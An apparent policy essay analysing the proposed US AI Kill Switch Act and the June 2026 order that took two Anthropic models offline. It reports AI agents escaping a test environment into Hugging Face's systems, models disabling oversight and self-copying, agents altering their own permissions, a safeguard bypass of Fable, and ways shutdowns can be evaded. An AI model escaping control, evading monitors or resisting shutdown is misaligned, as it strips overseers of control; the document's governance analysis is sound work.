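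The revenue threshold may leave out new models. Suppose a developer releases a model in March 2027 that earns $3 billion by December. If the law counts revenue model by model, the new model will have earned nothing in 2026, so the developer would not need a switch for it until January 2028. If the law adds up revenue from all the developer's expensive models, the older ones would bring the new one under the Act from the start. The bill lets the department settle this by revising the definitions of covered companies and technology. The department should count the combined revenue, since developers know least about a model's faults in its first months.

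### What a company would have to be able to do

A covered company would need the technical ability to stop its model from answering, cut off all users, suspend particular users and shut the whole system down. The ability to suspend particular users is the most relevant to misuse. It must cover any account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk of violating the law or the company's terms of service. Either the company or the department could identify the account. The bill does not oblige the company to suspend everyone the department names, but a developer that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator may find it hard to refuse.

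The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures for use when there is credible evidence of danger. A company might slow the model down, restrict its users or computing power, or disable one capability. It might also move a service that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. If an agent began to misuse its web browser, for example, the developer could turn off browsing and leave everything else running. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, states that the Act would establish this graduated framework, but the Act's text only requires the department to consider it.

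### When the government could order a shutdown

The department could give an emergency order only after a "covered incident", of which the bill lists four kinds:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a system.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
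- Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, or during "other structured testing".

Only the second kind of unintended conduct has to cause a minimum amount of harm. A coding agent that changed its own permissions to finish a job faster might count as a loss of control even if an engineer reversed the change a minute later. The company would have to report this within 15 days of finding out, which makes sense because small failures can give warning of large ones. But the same failure would also allow the department to issue an emergency order. The main safeguard is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy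 of the incident.

Before giving an order, the department would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and the records of what it did, and notify users as far as it could. Once the company confirmed that it had complied, the department would verify this by audit, inspection or other means. The department would also have to explain the order to Congress.

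The company would have 48 hours to petition the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The department would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal, so a company that filed at the deadline could wait a week after the order for an answer. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill gives customers no such rights, though a hospital that relies on a model may lose more from a shutdown than the developer does. The bill also sets no date for an order to lapse. Congress could add one, for instance by ending every order after 14 days unless a court extends it.

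### Twenty million dollars a day

A company that broke the rules would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The higher maximum would be ruinous for a company that only just met the revenue threshold, but not for a much larger one:

| Annual revenue (illustrative) | Average revenue per day | $20 million as a share of daily revenue |
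|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 1,460% |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 100% |
| $60 billion | $164 million | 12% |

Suppose the largest of these developers earns a third of its revenue, or $55 million a day, from the model that the department wants switched off. If running the model costs half of that, a shutdown would cost the developer about $27 million a day, more than the maximum fine. It would lose less if customers moved to its other models.

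In addition to the fine, the department could ask the attorney general to seek a court order, and executives who ignored that order could be in contempt. Congress could still make the fine a better deterrent by setting the maximum as a percentage of revenue. Under the bill, a minor violation or technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

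In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Roll Call reports that the agents used a GPT model and another model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI said it had been prompting the models to find complex ways to attack computer systems to measure their hacking ability. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, and Lieu's office claimed that the bill "addresses the problems" the breach caused.

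The text may not support that claim. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The department could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's computers, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the exception for "other structured testing" has no such condition. It might also deny that the agents had pursued an unintended goal. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the system "was directed to do something, and then did it".

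It is also unclear whether the bill's duties would extend to the unreleased model. OpenAI would be a covered company because of the models it sells, but nobody outside the company could use this one. SB 1047 would have avoided this problem because its shutdown duty began before training.

SC Media's *A ‘kill switch’ law only makes sense for a worst-case scenario* describes breaches by Anthropic and Meta models that also began in test environments. If the exception covers all such breaches, the bill would not apply to the best-known cases of AI systems attacking outsiders on their own. Testers need some exception, because they provoke bad behaviour on purpose and might do so less often if every instance were a reportable incident. Congress could limit the exception to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

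### A criminal customer

Suppose instead that a criminal uses a hosted model to break into hospital networks and demand ransoms. The bill would require the developer to be able to suspend his account, because he is breaking both the law and the terms of service. It is less clear whether the department could give an emergency order.

Whether a criminal's use of an AI agent counts as loss of control depends on what the bill means by conduct or goals that the "developer or operator" did not intend. If the criminal counts as the operator, the agent is doing what its operator wants, and there is no loss of control. If he is only a user, the agent is pursuing a goal that its developer never intended, and even a petty fraud might justify an order. The bill mentions operators and users separately in another passage, which supports the broader reading, but it would be strange to call an obedient agent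 out of control. The department cannot revise the definition of covered incidents, so the courts would probably have to decide. Congress could prevent the dispute by stating that misuse counts only when it causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage.

A known weakness in a model's safeguards would not be enough for an order either. Lieu's office criticises the government's "awkward" use of export law against two Anthropic models in June 2026. But that order followed a report that researchers had bypassed a safeguard, which is not one of the four kinds of incident.

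### An open-weight model with no hosted revenue

A developer that spends $150 million on computing to train a model, publishes the weights and earns nothing from hosting it would fall outside the Act. The model meets the Act's cost threshold, but the developer does not earn the required $500 million in revenue from it. The developer might also have no hosted service to switch off, and it could not stop people from running copies they had already downloaded.

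Companies that host the model for paying customers could have duties if they earned enough. But if five unrelated hosts each earned $200 million from it, none would reach the threshold, even though the model brought in $1 billion in total. When the department revises the definitions, the bill requires it to consider how developers make weights available, so the department could extend the duties to smaller hosts.

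### How to switch off a hosted model

A developer usually runs many identical copies of a popular model, on servers in several data centres. One program passes each request to a free copy, and another replaces copies that fail. Shutting the model down takes several steps, and each of them can leave something running:

| Step | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new requests | New answers, for one user or for everyone | Answers in progress; programs that an agent has already started on other computers |
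| Revoke credentials | An agent's access to email, databases and other services | Access through credentials that nobody knew the agent had |
| Stop the servers | All answers from those servers | Copies in other data centres or with other cloud providers |
| Lock away the weights | Restarting the model | Copies that somebody has stolen or downloaded |

Refusing requests is the quickest step and can be very precise. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the halt order works even if the agent tries to evade it.

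Credentials matter because an agent does most of its damage through other systems. The developer often cannot cancel an agent's credentials because they belong to the customer who deployed it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes security specialists who advise companies to list all their agents and give each its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it. If 50 agents share one password, a company cannot cancel one agent's access without cutting off the other 49. The specialists also suggest sending agents' traffic through a gateway, where the company can look for sudden bursts of activity or unusually large data transfers.

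A shutdown also has to overcome systems designed to keep the service running. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) explains that data centres have backups that preserve work during an outage. If engineers turn off some servers, the software may treat this as a fault and start new copies of the model elsewhere. They have to set the controlling software to run no copies, separately at each cloud provider. If a developer has 3,000 servers and its command fails to reach 1 percent of them, 30 will continue to answer requests. When a cloud provider sells the model through its own service, the developer may need the provider's staff to switch off those copies, and may need a contract that obliges them to do so immediately.

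Stopping the model may not stop an agent that was using it. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that sends the model instructions and carries out its decisions. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen points out that the harness can replace one model with another. If OpenAI cuts the connection, the harness can switch to Anthropic, another American provider or a Chinese model. The harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code, running on a computer that the model's developer does not control. Developers could share warnings about a dangerous agent so that each can refuse it, but an agent with its own copy of an open-weight model would not need access through any developer.

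Developers should also keep the shutdown controls out of the model's reach. The Future of Life Institute's Hamza Chaudhry, quoted in Lieu's press release, notes that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. A model cannot change controls it has no credentials for, even if it helps run the rest of the company's network. The controls should also be out of reach of a hacker who breaks into the main network, and shutting down the whole service might require two employees' approval.

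Another approach is to put the switch in the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would stop working without a valid licence, according to Axios. Disabling the chips could stop a model on a private cluster, where no cloud provider can intervene. The scheme would not affect the many chips already in use, and whoever issued the licences would have enormous power over computing on the new ones.

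### Customers, fallback models and drills

Businesses can lose important services without warning when a model goes offline. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warns that a switch used too readily, or without clear standards, could cause economic harm. ITPro adds that smaller companies are more exposed because many depend on the same few frontier models, while larger companies can afford to use several.

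A fallback model reduces the damage from a shutdown. A hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' records could switch to an earlier version of the same model, as the Kill Switch Act suggests, or to another developer's model. An earlier version is easier to adopt because it usually works with the same software, but it may share the fault that led to the shutdown. Another developer's model avoids this, but the instructions that the hospital wrote for the old model may not work as well with it. The new model may also be overloaded when everyone else switches at the same time. If a model that handles 60 percent of all requests goes offline, its competitors have to handle two and a half times their normal traffic. For the most critical work, the safest fallback is staff who can still do it by hand.

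The Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models, but it does not explicitly require drills. An untested switch may fail because an engineer has changed the network or a supplier has opened a new data centre. A developer could practise by shutting down one region at a time while others take over the work, and measure how long the last copy takes to stop responding. It should also start a few agents with test credentials and check that they lose access. An independent observer could add a hidden copy of the model to see whether the developer finds it.

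Within 180 days of enactment, the department would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards, which could describe such drills. But the binding rules would be due after 90 days, so companies might have to build their systems before seeing the standards.

### Brussels, Sacramento and London

The European Commission has a broader power over models than the Kill Switch Act would give the US government. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission could act on a risk of misuse before anyone is hurt, because its power is not limited to a fixed list of incidents. It can first discuss the problem with the provider and accept binding commitments instead.

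A provider that ignores such a request risks the AI Act's fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For a developer with revenue of $60 billion, the fine could reach $1.8 billion, equal to 90 days of the maximum American penalty. But Article 93 does not require providers to build and maintain a shutdown capability in advance. A provider that had never prepared for a withdrawal might take days to carry one out.

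In California, Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026, almost two years after his veto, creating a panel of experts to draft a guide to AI safety. He blamed the federal government's "abject failure" to oversee AI. According to The Indian Express, the panel will also consider how a kill switch for advanced systems could work, but the order does not require any company to have one.

The British government has rejected a domestic kill switch. TechRadar's *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'* reports the Cabinet Office's view that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing, hosting and misusing it elsewhere. That is true of loss of control, which could start in any country, but less convincing for ordinary criminals, many of whom would be inconvenienced if the services they use cut them off. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial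 Intelligence* notes that British export law might already cover some AI technology, but the law's main purpose is to stop exports rather than domestic use.

### For and against the federal bill

Lieu argues that the government needs clear authority over AI systems because they now take actions, such as making financial transactions, instead of only answering questions. Supporters quoted by his office say no law guarantees that developers could stop a malfunctioning system. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the requirement to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll shows that the general idea is popular, but not that voters would support these definitions or the department's power to give orders.

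Thierer doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He is probably right about fast attacks, since the department would first have to work out what had happened and consult two other parts of the government. The bill would do more good by ensuring that developers can act themselves, because their engineers may notice a problem hours or days before officials do. Thierer also fears that companies would do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. That is a reason to write good rules and revise them often, but even a low minimum would be an improvement for a company with no working switch.

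His warning that officials could abuse a kill switch over communications technology is harder to answer. Reason reports that a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of concerns that it could threaten free speech. An official could take a popular chatbot offline during an election campaign and cite a minor loss-of-control incident as justification. The order would take effect before any court had seen the evidence, and the election could be over before a judge ruled on whether it was proportionate.

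*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when this would be justified. The bill gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would decide what to turn off, within a list of possible actions. The thresholds for acting, ten deaths and $100 million, are clear, but "loss of control" is too vague for companies to predict when they might receive an order.

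CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper chip was an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s, for which officials would have held spare keys. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Act would give direct control of the switch to the developer, not the government. A switch could still attract attackers who want to disable many services at once.

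Other critics want the law to concentrate on prevention. SC Media's article argues that a kill switch comes too late, because the model has already acted by the time anyone uses it, and that the real failure in this year's breaches was giving agents too much access. Bill Gates would rather require monitoring. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that he thinks AI systems cannot yet seize computers by themselves and resist shutdown. Both proposals are compatible with a shutdown duty. A developer with good monitoring still needs a way to stop what it finds, and limits on access will sometimes fail.

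### The bill in December 2026

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee when Broadband Breakfast reported on it on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, and told Bloomberg Government that this "can be done in a lame duck session". On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a similar bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, sponsored by the Republican senator John Kennedy.

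In early December the Associated Press found no consensus in Congress on which AI proposals should become law (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, WPXI). If the bill lapses, its sponsors will be better placed to try again. House Democrats have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in what will be the majority party, and Lau and colleagues report that Moran will help lead a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. But President Trump would still have to sign the bill, and before the midterm elections he threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority.

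## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the US government used export law to take two Anthropic models out of service: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. It had no statute authorizing a shutdown. Export law mainly governs goods and technical information that are transferred to foreign recipients, but a hosted model stays on its developer's servers.

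### From 12 June to 1 July

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received approval to release it.

According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official telephoned the company at 1 p.m. that Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main sentence, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*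 (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

The order did not prohibit Americans from using the models, but it took effect at once and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it cut off everyone. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order applied even to its own foreign employees. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

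Mythos came back first, on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic, so Anthropic no longer had to sort users by nationality and only had to know which organisation a user worked for. Anthropic had already limited Mythos to partners it selected, so Lutnick could have drawn up a list of approved organisations before cutting them off. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, and left Fable blocked.

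Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. He said in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that he could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Foreign security partners waited longer for Mythos because Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government.

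### How export law can bind one company overnight

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover software and technical information as well as goods, and some transfers count as exports even if nothing crosses a border. If a company in California gives controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, which lawyers call a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign under this rule.

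The department usually creates new controls by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. It can act much faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A chip maker can comply by cancelling some shipments, whereas Anthropic had to identify foreigners among its existing users.

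Lutnick cited two legal powers, and neither fits the order well. One concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order applied to every foreigner. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The department could argue that Chinese agents can pose as customers from anywhere, but that is a reason to check foreign customers carefully and hardly explains a ban on hospitals and power companies in allied countries.

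The other power allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had first followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires. *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria for reversing it.

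### Is remote use an export?

Anthropic's users receive only the model's answers, never the model itself. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might claim to control: the weights, particular outputs, and any access to the running model.

The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees with access to them. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

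Some outputs might also count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Controlled items could include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable gave a foreign user instructions for building such a tool, Anthropic would arguably have exported them. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter did not name any such outputs or the controlled items they related to. It restricted the whole model, including its use for drafting letters. Rozenshtein thinks the government could justify this only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous outputs.

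The broadest claim, that any use of the model is an export, has the least support. To make a deemed export, the company has to "release" technology or source code to a foreigner. The Harvard essay cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release. The bureau has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. Rozenshtein infers that existing law doesn't cover remote use from the Remote Access Security Act, the bill on foreign access to rented chips, which the House would hardly have needed to pass otherwise.

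The department's best reply is probably that answers can carry some of a model's abilities abroad through distillation, the training of a rival model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing answers to object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't easily read. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is persuasive for ordinary customers, who ask far too few questions to copy a model. It is less persuasive for a customer who collects millions of answers for training, but the government could have targeted bulk use without banning everyone else.

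Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. The Harvard essay calls this plausible, but it would have fit poorly with the company's better argument, that it does not distribute the model to users because they receive no part of it.

A control that explicitly listed model weights would have given the government a stronger legal basis, though not for restricting remote use. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have created such a control. The bureau announced its rescission on 13 May 2025, almost four months after President Trump's inauguration, not immediately on his return to office, as Rozenshtein writes. Sanctions law is another possible basis, since the Treasury already prohibits providing some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from sanctions powers,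 and AI answers may qualify.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer that builds software for lawyers, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Some of its developers work from Canada, and it says it lost a model it was building into its products. The company argues that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit, which left the court with much less reason to rule.

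### The dispute over the bypass

The government and Anthropic agree that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how dangerous the workaround was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI official, gave the government's account on 13 June. He said a trusted partner had broken the barrier between Fable and the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that he said the administration then acted "reluctantly". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a White House official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". The South Korean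 outlet Digital Today reports that officials had the National Security Agency (NSA) review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient before acting.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its statement of 12 June, it said the government had given it only spoken evidence, and that the technique essentially meant asking Fable to read a program and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found in a demonstration were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

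Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail, some of it less favourable to the company. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which the first statement did not mention. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If these results are right, taking Fable offline did not deprive attackers of any capability shown in the report, because other models had the same capabilities.

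They do not prove that the bypass was harmless. A technique that defeats a safeguard once might work on more dangerous requests, and the important question on 12 June was how much else this one could unlock. Anthropic classifies bypasses as minor, narrow but harmful, or universal. Minor ones only unlock tasks it had blocked as a precaution, while universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. It classified Amazon's bypass as minor and said nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable. The government has published no evidence to the contrary, but neither the Amazon report nor the NSA's review is public, so outsiders cannot check Anthropic's classification.

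Anthropic then trained a new filter that, by the company's measurement, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also interrupts more harmless programming work than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The finding on the old safeguards is awkward for the department, which had shut down the model while they were in use.

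The bypass also doesn't explain why Lutnick banned Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to selected partners. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives another reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Semafor later reported that US officials thought some of Anthropic's partners were too close to China, apparently referring to a South Korean telecommunications company. Concern about Chinese access fits the cited rule on military intelligence better than the bypass does, and would also explain why American organisations got Mythos back first. But officials could have cut off only the suspected partner.

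Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Amazon's role is also ambiguous because it both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, as the foreign policy think tank CEPA notes.

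### The case for acting quickly

Officials had to decide before anyone could test the bypass thoroughly. Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. If Amazon's technique had opened those abilities to the public, attackers could have used them within hours, and nobody could have undone the resulting break-ins. A mistaken suspension delays customers' work and costs them money, but the developer can restore the service. When Anthropic declined to pause, the government had no statute written for the purpose, so it used the existing one that worked fastest.

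Anthropic also accepts the principle behind the order. In an essay published two days earlier, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing finds unacceptable risks, but he also wanted protection against political favouritism. The shutdown may have sped up useful work, since Anthropic improved the filter within three weeks and promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

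James Lewis of CEPA thinks the government overstated the danger. Hackers have used automated tools to find software flaws for years, and he counts at least four other countries with hacking abilities close to those of the United States. He concedes that, by some estimates, Mythos can do in hours what takes other tools weeks. That speed would matter a great deal to a criminal with many targets, but Lewis's objection is still strong against a ban lasting weeks. Urgency could justify suspending Fable for a few days while engineers tested the bypass, though this justification weakens each day that testing finds nothing worse. Urgency never justified taking Mythos away from trusted defenders.

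### The order and the Kill Switch Act

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu presents his AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, as an answer to this episode, including to models with "insufficient guardrails". The bill would have handled the case very differently:

| | Order of 12 June | H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported bypass and a stated risk of use by foreign military intelligence | One of four kinds of incident, which must already have happened outside testing |
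| Evidence | No supporting evidence in the letter | A finding by the Secretary of Homeland Security; no standard of proof |
| Notice | 90 minutes by telephone, according to Anthropic; none for customers | None before the order; the company must tell users afterwards, and the department must report to Congress |
| Proportionality | Both models, for every foreign person | Action in proportion to the incident |
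| Appeal | An application for a licence | A petition within 48 hours; a federal appeals court within 60 days |

The bill is better on proportionality and appeal, but only slightly better on evidence. The department would have to determine that an incident had occurred, but it wouldn't have to show the company its evidence before giving the order. The bill protects companies more carefully against fines, which would require notice and an opportunity for a hearing first, than against orders that interrupt their service.

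A reported bypass alone would not be a "covered incident". In Amazon's tests, Fable did not interfere with a shutdown or hide anything from its monitors, and the tests caused no deaths or $100 million losses. The nearest match in the text that the U.S. House of Representatives received is a system that alters its own safety restrictions without permission, but in a bypass a person finds wording that the safeguards miss, and the system alters nothing. The exclusion for structured testing would probably apply to Amazon's researchers in any case. If criminals later used the same technique to do $100 million of damage, the government would have a much better argument for an order, but only after the harm had occurred.

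A less drastic part of the bill, which would require Anthropic to be able to suspend a "use pattern", might have helped. A particular way of prompting Fable could count as such a pattern, and the company's new filter blocks it. But as with individual accounts, the bill does not clearly let the department order a suspension.

Congress could close the gap by letting the government order a short suspension when a bypass gives many people a dangerous ability they cannot get elsewhere. The standard could draw on a scoring system that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion. The government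 could have checked this in a day by giving the same tasks to other models. The companies that would face such orders should not write the standard alone.

Lieu was one of the four members who questioned Lutnick in June, but his bill would not change the Commerce Department's powers, so a future secretary could send the same kind of letter and avoid the new limits.

### Defenders, customers and OpenAI

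The order hurt many people who were using the models to protect computer systems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order cut off defenders working for America's international partners. Attackers who had another capable model could continue. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the order.

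Businesses that had built products on Fable had little protection. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, explains that contracts usually give customers a credit for a short outage and a right to leave after a long one, and that the government's 18-day suspension fell between the two. It recommends writing such suspensions into contracts and keeping a second model ready. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also from a law firm, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks could allow the next order to be narrower, but developers would have to collect passports or similar documents from millions of people who are under no suspicion.

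OpenAI restricted its next model without receiving an export order. On 26 June it said it had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that let developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it to trusted partners. He disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The NSA would use classified tests to decide which models the scheme covered. After the letter to Anthropic, a developer had good reason to treat a government request as an instruction. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he used the language of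 a licensing system, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports.

### Allied governments and American models

On 5 June the Trump administration issued a national security directive that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. A week later it made Anthropic disable a system that allied governments were using to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* contrasts the two actions and quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who warned that a country can be "unplugged overnight" if it depends on others for technology.

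The European Commission presented a technology sovereignty package the same month. Chavez (2026) reports in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wanted to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. One proposal in the package, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would sort services into four levels. The lowest would require infrastructure in the EU, and the highest would require a supply chain free from foreign interference. Public bodies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work.

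Chavez, who has worked for Google and Microsoft, doubts that this will achieve much against a cut-off, because a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software or models. A French hospital using Mythos through a French cloud company would have lost it on 12 June like everyone else. American providers have tried to reassure customers in other ways. Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners can use if it has to stop serving them. Such arrangements can slow a cut-off, but a company still has to obey its government. The proposed levels would protect Europe more if they led it to develop its own models, but that would be expensive and might leave it with weaker ones for years.

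### Rules for cutting off access

Since only the United States can limit its own powers, Chavez wants it to promise allies that it will follow fixed rules. It could cut off a trusted partner only for serious reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users or stealing model weights. It would normally have to give notice, identify its legal authority and let the partner fix the problem first. It would have to consider slowing a service down or handing it over under supervision before cutting it off completely, and essential public services such as health care would keep running. It could act faster in an emergency. If it restricted a whole model rather than a particular customer, it would have to justify the scope and choose the narrowest restriction that works.

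The requirement to choose the narrowest restriction would have made the most difference in June. The department could have asked Anthropic to block Amazon's technique or turn off security work on Fable, and let partners it had no reason to suspect keep access to Mythos. Chavez proposes testing the rules in export deals and then writing them into law, because a president can cancel a promise that has no statute behind it. Leaders at the June summit of the G7 group of industrial democracies reportedly discussed a similar channel for trusted partners.

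The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes rules that would also protect American users. The government would publish its criteria, and the Commerce Department could restrict a model only after CAISI had made a written finding. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless there was new evidence. The department would have had to explain its reasons in June if a written finding had been required. But the 30-day limit would not have shortened this shutdown, which lasted 18 days. For a popular commercial model, an initial limit of one week would be more useful.

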